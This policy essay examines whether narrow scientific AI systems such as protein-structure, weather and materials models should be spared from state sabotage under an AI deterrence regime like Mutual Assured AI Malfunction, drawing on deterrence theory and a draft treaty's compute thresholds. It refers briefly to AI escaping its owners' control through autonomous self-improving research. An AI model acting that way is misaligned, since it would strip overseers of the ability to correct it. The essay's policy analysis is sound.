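# Should narrow scientific AI be exempt from threats of sabotage under an AI deterrence regime?

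## What would it mean to exempt a scientific AI system from deterrent threats?

Deterrence means trying to stop another party from doing something by threatening a response that would make it not worth doing. States have practised it with nuclear weapons since the mid-twentieth century. Some strategists now expect them to use it against the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. On this view, a state that saw a rival close to building such a system would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would hold everyone back. A deterrence regime is a standing situation of this kind.

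Most AI projects are very different from an attempt to build superintelligence. Research groups, for example, train AI systems to predict protein shapes, next week's weather or the stability of a new crystal. An exemption would be a declared understanding that rivals will not threaten or attack a class of such systems, possibly on conditions such as inspection.

No government has announced a deterrence regime against superintelligence projects or an exemption from one. Even the more familiar kind of deterrence, which aims to prevent sabotage of a country's own AI rather than threaten sabotage of others', is undeveloped. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the lack of a clear American posture as a significant gap and recommends that the United States threaten sanctions and diplomatic consequences against states that steal or sabotage American AI. The following discussion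 of exempting scientific systems therefore relies on proposals and what one can infer from them.

### Models, training and computation

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer feeds the function examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this many millions of times. To run the trained model, a computer applies the finished weights to new input from a user. Training is usually one long, expensive job. Running the model costs little per use, although a service with millions of users can keep whole datacenters busy. The finished model is a file that anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run.

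The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. One such operation, say the multiplication of two numbers, is a FLOP (a floating-point operation). For the kind of network behind most language models, engineers use the approximation

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments or other small units of data that the model processes in training. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to compute an output for each token and four more to work out how the weights should change. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens thus takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second, with no idle time, would need about 33 hours. Scientific models often have other architectures, for which the factor differs, but the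 unit is the same, and an operation spent on protein data counts exactly as much as one spent on text.

A narrow system serves one field or task and cannot readily do unrelated ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly defines narrow AI as AI whose functions stay within specific domains. It contrasts this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do a wide range of unrelated tasks, whether or not it qualifies as AGI. A frontier project is an effort to build general-purpose models that match or surpass the best existing ones.

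A "foundation model" is a model that its developer trains on broad data and that others then adapt to many uses. The data and uses can all fall within a single science. For example, a model trained on the genomes of thousands of species might serve dozens of purposes in biology and still be unable to write a letter. A rule that exempted narrow systems but threatened foundation models would both exempt and threaten this model.

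Scientific AI systems include protein structure models, which take in a sequence of amino acids, the chemical units that make up a protein, and predict the position in space of each part of the folded molecule. They usually also estimate how reliable the prediction is. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best known. Other protein models work in reverse. The user specifies a shape or a function, and the model proposes sequences that might have it. These belong to the biological design models, which predict or propose proteins, genomes or other biological material.

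A weather model takes in recent temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at points on a grid around the globe and at several heights. It predicts the same quantities for a few hours later. Forecasters feed that prediction back in as the next input and repeat the step until they have a forecast for a week or more.

A materials model takes in the elements in a crystal or molecule and the arrangement of their atoms. It predicts a property, very often the energy of the arrangement, which chemists use to judge whether the material would hold together. Some materials models instead start from a desired property and propose arrangements. Either way, a laboratory has to make the substance and test it.

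A system like this can be far better than any person within its field. Third Way's *what is the artificial intelligence singularity*, an explainer from an American think tank, even says that narrow superintelligence already exists. Its examples are AlphaFold, which quickly does work that used to take years of experiments, and AlphaZero, which beats every human at chess, shogi and Go. Superhuman performance alone would therefore be a bad trigger for sabotage, since it would make a chess program a target. Proponents of deterrence worry about breadth, and above all about the ability to do AI research.

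### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google), and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI). Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the leading powers already live under MAIM, whether or not anyone has declared it. The rest of the proposal is advice on making this situation less likely to end in war.

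In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the fullest argument for why rivals would take such a risk. They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. They mention missile defences, drones and destructive cyberweapons, but put more weight on the speed of development than on any single weapon. At the extreme, such a state might neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. Promises of peaceful intent would not help, because rivals could not safely rely on them. Russia, they write, would not be reassured by an American promise. The project might also escape its owners' control, which gives even allies a reason to want it stopped.

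The route Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider most plausible is an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, unlike today's research, in which AI assists people. AI systems would design their successors, which would design their own, at machine speed and with little human oversight. A lead of a few months could then grow until no rival could catch up. This is the main activity they propose to deter, so it is the closest thing MAIM has to a red line, an activity that triggers the threatened response. Critics say the line is unclear, and the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about red lines for autonomous research, partly because self-improvement is hard to define.

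The threatened response escalates in stages. First, intelligence agencies spy on the rival's projects to learn what is under way and where. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with the weights or training data, or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, a state can turn to overt cyberattacks, for example on a datacenter's cooling systems or nearby power plants. The next stage is physical strikes on datacenters, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider probably unnecessary. The last is a wider conflict in which states threaten things unrelated to AI.

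Hendrycks and Khoja think the middle rungs are quite feasible. Frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories guard their information poorly against a determined state, and a powerful government could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Unlike the nuclear deterrence it is modeled on, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on preemption. Hendrycks and Khoja are explicit that rivals disrupt a project when they perceive it as an imminent threat. A research institute that trained only weather models could therefore still be in danger if a rival believed it was training something else, and an exemption would protect it only as far as the rival could tell what it was doing.

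Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the threat. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt, among other objections, that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an unbridgeable one. Rendall and colleagues are sceptical about the upper rungs of the escalation ladder, because both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop an activity that looks harmless. But they think a state might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's leading systems were evidently in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement that a recursion might produce.

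That reasoning has an implication for science that Rendall and colleagues do not draw. Weather forecasting looks so harmless that a threat to knowingly fire a missile at a weather model is about the least credible on the ladder. If a deterrence regime endangers scientific projects, the more likely dangers are covert interference by a rival that has misjudged them and damage from an attack on something else.

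Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a similar arrangement called "Threat of Sabotage". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI. Of the four futures they compare, they rate this one as having a low risk of AI misuse, a middling risk of loss of control and a high risk of war. They argue that it stays stable only while states can monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Security would have to keep models away from terrorists while still letting rival governments in. They call thinking about the scenario nascent, which seems true of the whole subject.

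### What the MAIM paper allows

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognize that a threat against AI projects could target the wrong ones, and a short passage of their paper discusses how to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable use. A destabilizing project is one that rivals believe could give its owner decisive power or escape control. They argue that a state that can credibly threaten to disable a rival's datacenters can use that leverage to demand transparency, including inspections. With inspections, it no longer depends on spies alone to judge whether sabotage is justified. This coordination makes it less likely that anyone will disable a datacenter that merely runs AI services for consumers.

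In the passage's example, a datacenter running a consumer chatbot is acceptable because it serves finished models to the public, regardless of how broad those models are. The chatbot is usually a general-purpose model, and sometimes one of the most capable in the world. A project to train a new protein model would produce a narrow system, but it involves a training run on advanced chips, which from outside may look more like a frontier project than the chatbot service does. The passage does not settle whether this project would be exempt. A reader who takes "acceptable use" to cover everything short of a bid for dominance would spare the protein model, while one who treats the consumer example as the model for all exceptions would want to know a good deal more first.

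Biology raises a further difficulty because the MAIM paper's list of critical capabilities includes expert-level virology. The list describes what an AI system can do, regardless of its intended purpose. No weather model is close to having this capability, but a biological design model might be, depending on how one interprets "expert-level virology." A model that only proposes sequences cannot plan experiments or work out why they failed, as an expert virologist does, but its sequences could be the hardest part of what a malicious expert needs. So a system could be narrow by any ordinary definition and still contribute to a capability that the paper lists as critical.

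Virology aside, none of the scientific systems described above would cross the recursion red line if it were applied literally. A program that outputs wind speeds cannot design its successor, so exempting it would add nothing, because no threat applied to it. An exemption would matter more if the line were blurred, and Hendrycks and Khoja defend some ambiguity. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying where the threshold lies, and that no rival seems eager to test it. They would begin with ambiguous red lines and let continuing talks between states clarify them. An exemption could be an early result of those talks, identifying systems that are certainly on the safe side of the line while leaving its exact position vague, though this is an inference from their position and not something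 they propose.

### The model, the project and the building

"Spare scientific AI" could be a promise about three different things, and the rungs of the ladder do not threaten them equally.

An exemption could be a promise that rivals will not tamper with the model's weights or treat its possession or use as a provocation. This is the easiest promise to make, because once a developer has published a protein model's weights and laboratories on several continents hold copies, there is little left to sabotage. But it also offers little protection, since it does not cover the next version, which does not exist yet.

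A promise about the project would cover the people, the data and the training run that produce a model, which are the targets of covert sabotage. But a group that trains a materials model this year may train something broader next year with the same staff and budget, so a rival would want the exemption to end if the project's purpose changed, and would want a way to detect the change. The protected scientists may also be unable to tell whether the promise has been kept, because a training run that hackers have quietly degraded looks much like one that went badly. They could lose a year's work without ever learning that it was sabotaged.

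An exemption could hardly forbid espionage, because without inspections a rival would need to spy to confirm that the project is what its owners claim. A workable promise would presumably rule out only interference and anything more severe.

The third possibility is a promise not to attack the datacenter and its chips. Overt cyberattacks and physical strikes hit this shared infrastructure, so they affect every project that uses it. Cutting the power, for example, stops a weather forecast along with a language model. If a scientific model rents computing at a site that also hosts a frontier project, exempting only the model leaves it exposed, while exempting the site also protects the frontier project. The terms of an exemption therefore depend on how often scientific and frontier projects share a site.

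Commercial datacenters have already been attacked, though for other reasons. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon Web Services datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and a third in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that marked out Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster under construction near Abu Dhabi, as a potential target. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli airstrikes, and nothing in the report suggests that it wanted to halt a superintelligence project. Six months later, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted. Any scientific model running on the damaged machines would have gone down too, regardless of any promise to spare protein research.

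According to the same report, Emirati officials are considering splitting the wider campus into a network of sites, adding air defences and putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. Hendrycks and Khoja count on large datacenters remaining exposed under MAIM. If a rival hardened its development and also dismissed negotiations and demands for transparency, they would treat this as confirmation of belligerent intent. But missiles have been landing nearby, which gives the Emirates an ordinary reason to harden. A national weather service or a genomics institute in the same position would also want to harden its building, and anyone who promised to spare that building would have to specify whether hardening would count against the institution.

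## Why might a deterring state want to spare scientific AI, and why might it refuse?

A state that promised to spare a rival's weather service would be giving up an option, but it could hope for better deterrence in return. Rivals have more reason to hold back from superintelligence if doing so keeps the rest of their AI safe.

### Threats need assurances

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the threat "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who also believes "if you stop I won't". A person who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Schelling thought this especially important where one side fears a surprise attack, since an enemy who believes the attack is coming anyway has more reason to do what the threat forbids, and to do it sooner. By the same logic, a government that expected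 sabotage of all its large AI projects would have a reason to hurry the most powerful one.

An exemption for scientific AI would assure rivals that the deterring state does not want them to stop that work. In deterrence such assurances usually go unstated, and each year in which the target holds back and is not attacked confirms the bargain. Schelling noted that a threat meant to stop something already under way is closer to what he called compellence, a threat meant to make someone act. Assurances are then harder to convey and matter more. AI research is well under way in every country that a deterrence regime would cover, so a state that announced a red line tomorrow would be telling its rivals to stop some of their work but not the rest, and they would need to know which work to stop. Schelling remarks in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the victim of a threat may need an assurance about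 what the other side does not want.

More recently, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, stated that deterrence and compellence both require the target to believe that defiance will bring punishment and compliance will bring restraint. Governments seem to neglect assurances of restraint. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a 2025 book on coercion, the political scientist Reid Pauly cites counts in which American threats succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the method. He also finds about thirteen times as many threats as assurances in American national security strategies since 1987.

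Pauly's case studies concern nuclear weapons programmes. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whether or not they gave up their bombs. In the talks that produced the 2015 agreement with Iran, the Obama administration made clear that it was bargaining over the nuclear programme and not over missiles or foreign policy, so Iran could expect relief for a concession on that one subject. Pauly calls this disentangling demands. An exemption for scientific AI would similarly separate the demand to stop a bid for dominance from any grievance about a rival's technological progress in general. The evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from four countries and one episode partly contradicts it. Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 under the threat of American force, although nobody had tried to reassure it.

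A narrower threat is also easier to believe. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments currently see AI training as normal and missile strikes on datacenters as unacceptable, and that even sabotage by cyberattack could risk a nuclear response. A rival that threatened every large training run would be claiming that it would take that risk even to stop work on protein folding. If it threatened only an intelligence recursion, the danger it was trying to prevent would at least be somewhat proportionate to the risk it was accepting.

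Whether a narrower threat is easier to maintain depends on how often others would defy the broader one. Schelling notes that a deterrent threat can be out of all proportion to what it protects, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. However, universities and weather services would defy a threat against all AI training every week if they kept training their models as usual. The deterring state would have to attack them or show everyone that it won't carry out its threat. Sparing them would also free more of its spies and hackers to watch frontier projects.

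### What the target would keep

The more valuable scientific AI is to a country, the more an exemption reduces what that country gives up by complying.

Protein models have the most users. The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database, which Google DeepMind runs with the European Bioinformatics Institute, offers free predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Laboratories have determined roughly a thousandth as many structures by experiment. By late 2025, Google DeepMind counted over three million AlphaFold users in more than 190 countries. These numbers measure use, which is easier to count than the drugs or crops that may eventually result.

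The evidence of accuracy is better for weather forecasting, because forecasters can compare every prediction with what happened a few days later. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) accompanied a *Nature* paper published in August on a model that predicts a tropical cyclone's track, strength and wind structure together. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company equates this to about a decade of ordinary progress. The extra day matters a good deal because tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in the past fifty years.

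Forecasting storms live is a harder test than forecasting past ones. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the 2025 season, the first in which the US National Hurricane Center used AI models in real time. For Atlantic storms, Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the center's official track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The official forecasts, which human forecasters prepare with the help of many models, beat nearly every other model.

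The gap then widened. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that up to early September 2026, the model's track errors at five days were as much as 30 percent smaller than the official ones. The model only matched the center on storm strength, and its early predictions for Hurricane Lowell jumped about far more than the center's did, which is a drawback for anyone deciding whether to evacuate an island. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model pointed from the outset to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore.

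Everyday forecasts have improved as well. *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, reports that the centre's AI system has errors 5 to 15 percent lower than those of its physics-based system for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. But the AI system tends to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones, and the centre still regards the physics-based system as indispensable for fine detail. A country that lost its AI forecasts would therefore lose some hours or a day of warning, but would still have forecasts.

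The record of AI in materials is much more disputed. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant and colleagues (2023) announced 2.2 million new crystal structures from a Google DeepMind model called GNoME and identified about 380,000 as the most stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list the following year. They found scant evidence of compounds that were all three of new, credible and useful, and judged many to be trivial adaptations of known materials. Also in 2023, researchers reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) reanalysed its measurements in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They argued that in about two thirds of the claimed successes, the laboratory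 had probably made a known compound whose atoms are arranged with some disorder and misidentified it as a new, ordered one. These objections concern two early projects and do not show that later ones will fail. Still, a government would presumably try harder to protect its hurricane forecasts than a list of candidate crystals.

All these figures overstate what an exemption would protect, since a rival can do little to damage models and data that are already public. In August Google DeepMind publicly released the weights of its cyclone model. The release also gives the deterring state a selfish reason for restraint, because it would be sabotaging the successor to a model its own forecasters may be using. China benefits from this kind of AI too, as forecasters in Zhejiang province relied on their own AI typhoon model during the 2025 season.

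A simple calculation shows how such benefits could affect deterrence. Suppose that a state values a successful bid for AI dominance at G, that a sabotaged bid costs it C, and that its scientific AI is worth S. Let p be the probability that sabotage defeats the bid. If the regime forbids scientific AI as well, restraint is worth nothing, and a state that simply weighs expected values holds back only when

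(1 − p) × G − p × C < 0, which means p > G / (G + C)

If restraint lets the state keep its science, the zero on the right becomes S, and it holds back when

p > (G − S) / (G + C)

With illustrative values of G = 100, C = 50 and S = 15, the exemption lowers the required chance of successful sabotage from 67 to 57 percent. If the prize is ten times larger, at G = 1,000, the required chance falls only from 95 to 94 percent. An exemption would therefore do the most to restrain a government that sees AI mainly as a source of ordinary benefits, and very little to restrain the kind that proponents of MAIM worry about, which is convinced that superintelligence brings world domination.

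The calculation assumes that a state whose bid fails loses its science too. If rivals promised to spare the science whatever happened, the required chance in the first example would be 63 percent instead of 57, because the state would lose less if its bid failed. An exemption therefore deters better if a state forfeits it by making a bid. This is hard on the scientists, who could lose their work because of a project they had no part in.

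### Reasons to refuse

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. The target cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its capability to carry out the threat is credible.
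5. Its will to do so is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target could gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis applies the list to MAIM as a whole and does not discuss an exemption for science. On the argument so far, an exemption should make the deterring state's will more credible, and it makes defiance somewhat less attractive relative to compliance. But it conflicts with the first condition on the list, because it leaves a gap in the red line. A rival might use a project labeled as scientific to take the unwanted action without crossing the line.

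It could do so in small steps. Abecassis uses the strategists' term "salami slicing" for progress so gradual that no single step justifies a response. In Schelling's example, a child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands up, then wades. Similarly, an institute might start with a protein model, then add scientific papers to the training data so that biologists can ask it questions in English. It might then teach the system to write analysis code, and later let it plan its own experiments. Each addition has a respectable scientific purpose, but the institute may end up with a general-purpose model that can also do AI research. A rival could object at any point if there were no exemption, but an exemption would give the institute a recognized right to the first version and a decent argument for each later one.

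Abecassis argues that frontier capabilities advance broadly, so that a model built to excel at programming probably gets better at AI research too, and that developers can extend a model's abilities considerably after training. This is true of general-purpose models, but not of a program that outputs only wind, temperature and pressure on a grid. The argument is therefore a weak objection to exempting weather models, but a strong one to exempting "science", since developers could claim a scientific purpose for almost any AI project.

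A state's willingness to spare scientific AI also depends on where it draws the red line. Abecassis thinks the start of an intelligence recursion is far too late a trigger, because a recursion might run too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would take months to years on most projections, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if it proved faster. Abecassis would prefer earlier lines in any case, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters, and accepts that this would delay some other benefits of AI. A state that threatened only recursion could spare weather models while giving up almost nothing. If it threatened large concentrations of chips, a big scientific datacenter would be over the line, and sparing it would leave a rival with the hardware the threat was meant to deny.

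A deterring state might also refuse because it could use threats against scientific projects as leverage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular because the deterring state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, but it can make a convincing threat only if it already knows. He suggests that one way out would be to threaten things with no clear link to dangerous AI, including AI projects that aren't destabilizing. He says such threats appear to be unprecedented and expects states to resist the blackmail. A government that wanted to keep this option would not promise to exempt scientific projects such as protein research.

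Exempting scientific AI could also weaken a state's other threats. During the Cold War, Schelling thought that if the Soviet Union began to hedge its threats over distant allies, others would start to question its threats everywhere, since some commitments work only while they look absolute. Similarly, once a state has announced that it will overlook some large training runs, its rivals may wonder which others it would overlook. However, a threat against all AI training would be hard to believe in the first place, so the state would lose little credibility by narrowing it. The worry is stronger for a threat that is already narrow and that rivals already take seriously.

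A deterring state might also refuse because it can't easily see what a rival is doing. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that chips, computing power and datacenters are poor guides to progress, partly because better algorithms can matter as much. American officials were surprised in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a strong model with much less infrastructure than its American competitors used. Arnold also warns that the United States could mistake China's stockpiling of advanced chips for a race to superintelligence, and prepare to sabotage it, when China was only getting ready to offer cloud computing nationwide. He doubts that either country would tell acceptable projects from destabilizing ones accurately and in time.

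Arnold's argument supports both sides. A declared list of scientific projects could prevent some false alarms. But a deceptive state could also use the list to choose a cover for its secret project, and Arnold already expects states to spread false information that understates their progress. For the deterring state, missing a bid for superintelligence would be much worse than wrongly sabotaging a weather model. The sabotage would be an outrage and might provoke retaliation, but after a missed bid the state may, on MAIM's own assumptions, lose its independence. A government that accepted those assumptions would tend to refuse any exemption it could not check.

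### Would an ambiguous red line reassure a weather service?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line need not be precise. They cite the uncertain threshold for a nuclear response to cyberattacks, and deliberately loose legal terms such as "reasonable", which constrain people effectively. Tax law mostly avoids such terms, and they consider it particularly fragile. But they think a threat to sabotage anything called "AGI" would mean too little to shape a rival's expectations. If talks between states failed to clarify the line, an early act of sabotage would itself convey that a project had gone too far.

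Deterrence can work without a precise line. A company close to automating its own research knows roughly what worries its rivals, but if it does not know exactly when they would act, every further step carries some risk. It can lower that risk by keeping human researchers in charge or letting inspectors in. Ambiguity also discourages salami slicing, because nobody can plan to stop just short of a line whose position is unknown. Schelling goes further, suggesting that a country unable to set reliable trip-wires might get some of the same effect by placing an occasional booby trap at random.

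A weather service that buys thousands of advanced chips may be nowhere near building a superintelligence, but to outsiders its purchases could resemble those of a company that is trying to build one. It therefore has reason to care exactly what would provoke sabotage. By comparison, a country that does not attack power grids need not care how much damage to a grid would bring a nuclear response, since it knows it is far from that threshold. The weather service can hardly make itself look less suspicious without knowing which of its features look suspicious. It could buy fewer chips, but then its forecasts would suffer.

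The legal analogy fails at the same point. People can live with a word like "reasonable" because a court hears them before it punishes them and earlier rulings show roughly what the word covers. Sabotage comes without a hearing. A frontier company might take an early act of sabotage as a warning that it had gone too far, but a weather service that had done nothing wrong would learn only that it was a target.

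The service also could not rely on a rival's past behaviour for reassurance. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that an assurance's credibility depends on the power of the state that gives it and that state's reputation for restraint. No state has yet had the chance to earn such a reputation under an AI deterrence regime. There may also be several deterring states, and an assurance from one does not bind the others. A Chinese promise to spare American weather models would be less reassuring if Russia had not made one too. Pauly found that targets of coercion worry about this. Libya, for example, accepted its 2003 disarmament bargain only after the United States and Britain had kept potential spoilers out of the talks.

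Ambiguity therefore affects the two projects differently, and a deterring state can set a separate policy for each. Schelling allows that a state may keep an enemy guessing on purpose, but adds that if it wants the enemy to know what would satisfy it, it has to communicate this credibly. A deterring state could promise not to interfere with weather models and still keep the threshold for frontier projects vague. Protein models and broader scientific systems would be harder to exempt this way. Where one of them might be close to a capability that rivals fear, the state could have good reason to keep its intentions unclear.

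## How do existing proposals and laws separate narrow AI from general AI?

A promise to spare weather models from sabotage would require a definition of a weather model. Sparing scientific AI more broadly would require a definition that nobody could stretch to cover a frontier project. Nobody has written such a definition for deterrence, but several proposals to ban superintelligence and several laws that regulate AI already separate narrow systems from general ones. Some distinguish them by the amount of computation used in training, and others by the range of tasks, the purpose or the kind of data.

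### A training ban with exceptions

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this is missing and describe their numbers as best guesses.

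This treaty differs from a deterrence regime because its members would consent to the limits, but it includes a similar threat. If a state persisted in working towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the work by other means. The activities the treaty permits are therefore roughly those that members would have agreed not to sabotage.

Three tiers of training computation set the limits:

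- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval or monitoring.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval in advance and has to accept monitoring.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned.

Training computation is approximately six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with one billion parameters therefore reaches the lower mark after about 1.7 trillion tokens, and one with ten billion parameters reaches the upper mark after about 17 trillion. The upper mark is slightly below the computation used to train strong language models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 operations, and the largest biological models have reached the same range.

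Before a training run in the middle tier begins, a state must give the treaty's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause. A European weather centre that wanted to train a model of this size would need consent from both the United States and China.

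The code may also use only methods on an approved list, which the draft calls the AI Technique Whitelist. Inspectors can then treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research. This is a problem for science, where models often need their own architectures because the atoms in a molecule or the air around the globe are not arranged like words in a sentence. A new design for modelling ocean currents could not go ahead in this tier until the technical body added it to the list, even if it had little to do with general intelligence.

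None of these tiers depends on what the model does. A training run is any computation that optimizes an AI's parameters, and the definition of AI is so broad that Scher and colleagues think it may need narrowing to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. That reason is weaker for a weather model, because its developers know it will not learn to write malware, even if they don't know how accurate it will be.

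Two details of the draft treaty could unintentionally restrict scientists. First, it counts either the total number of operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a physics model trained with 32-bit numbers would presumably count for more than its raw total. Second, it limits further training of any model that existed before the treaty to 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues mainly intend this to stop people from improving powerful models whose weights are already public, but it would also mean that a weather service updating an old model with new observations would face a limit ten times lower than if it trained a new one.

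### The exemption clause and the presumption

Article IV(4) of the draft comes closer than anything else in these texts to the exemption that scientific AI would need. It lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. For these activities, the body can allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP under its oversight, or it can presume approval for runs in the middle tier, so that inspectors would need a reason to refuse them.

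A protein model for drug design might qualify as medical technology. Weather and materials models would have to qualify under "other activities", and the clause gives no criteria for what is safe. The decision is also political, because the Director-General answers to an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China, and either country can veto an exception.

A mutual veto makes sense in a treaty between rivals, since neither would trust the other to exempt its own projects. But it also lets each country use exceptions as leverage in unrelated disputes. China could hold up an American cyclone model over a trade dispute, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese one. A model that got an exception would apparently still have to keep to the approved techniques, because the clause doesn't lift that requirement.

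The thresholds can also change. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change them immediately for thirty days, after which the Executive Council has to agree. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language-model ability falls by a factor of three each year. They propose restricting research partly to stop this decline. If the restrictions failed and the technical body lowered the ban's threshold to keep pace, after four years it would be 10^24 / 3^4, or about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, close to where monitoring now begins. Scientific models would then fall under the ban because of progress in language models, without having become any larger or more dangerous.

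Suppose a weather service trains a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without an exception. Under Article II, unauthorized development that breaks the limits of Article IV "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The presumption would apply to the weather model even though it plainly could not do this.

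The presumption makes enforcement easier. Inspectors do not have to prove what a developer intended, and a developer cannot escape by calling a project science, which was the main worry about exempting "science" from a deterrence regime. But it puts honest scientists at risk if they miscount their operations or neglect to apply. The draft includes a dispute process meant to limit unnecessary action against violators, and the weather service could presumably explain itself there. Still, under this rule a large model needs authorization to be safe even if it is scientific, so a deterrence regime that copied the rule would exempt only registered projects.

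### Permitted research

Article VIII of the draft restricts research as well as training, since better algorithms could make up for less computation. The restrictions cover improvements in training general-purpose models, methods for training superintelligence outside monitored sites, and advances in making or designing AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which is banned.

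The same article permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as the research does not advance general cognitive capabilities. No other proposal discussed here endorses scientific AI so explicitly. But this permission does not extend to large training runs. A climate group could freely publish a new method but would still need an exception under Article IV to train a model of 2 × 10^24 FLOP with it.

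The permission is also less secure than it looks, because fields and methods overlap. Materials science is encouraged and chip fabrication is restricted, so it is unclear how the technical body would treat a materials model that proposed a better insulator for AI chips. Methods developed for one task can also prove useful for others. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, cut the computation needed for a given performance about sevenfold. The Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 tested it mainly on translation between languages, which then looked like a fairly specific application. A protein researcher with no interest in general AI might make a comparable discovery.

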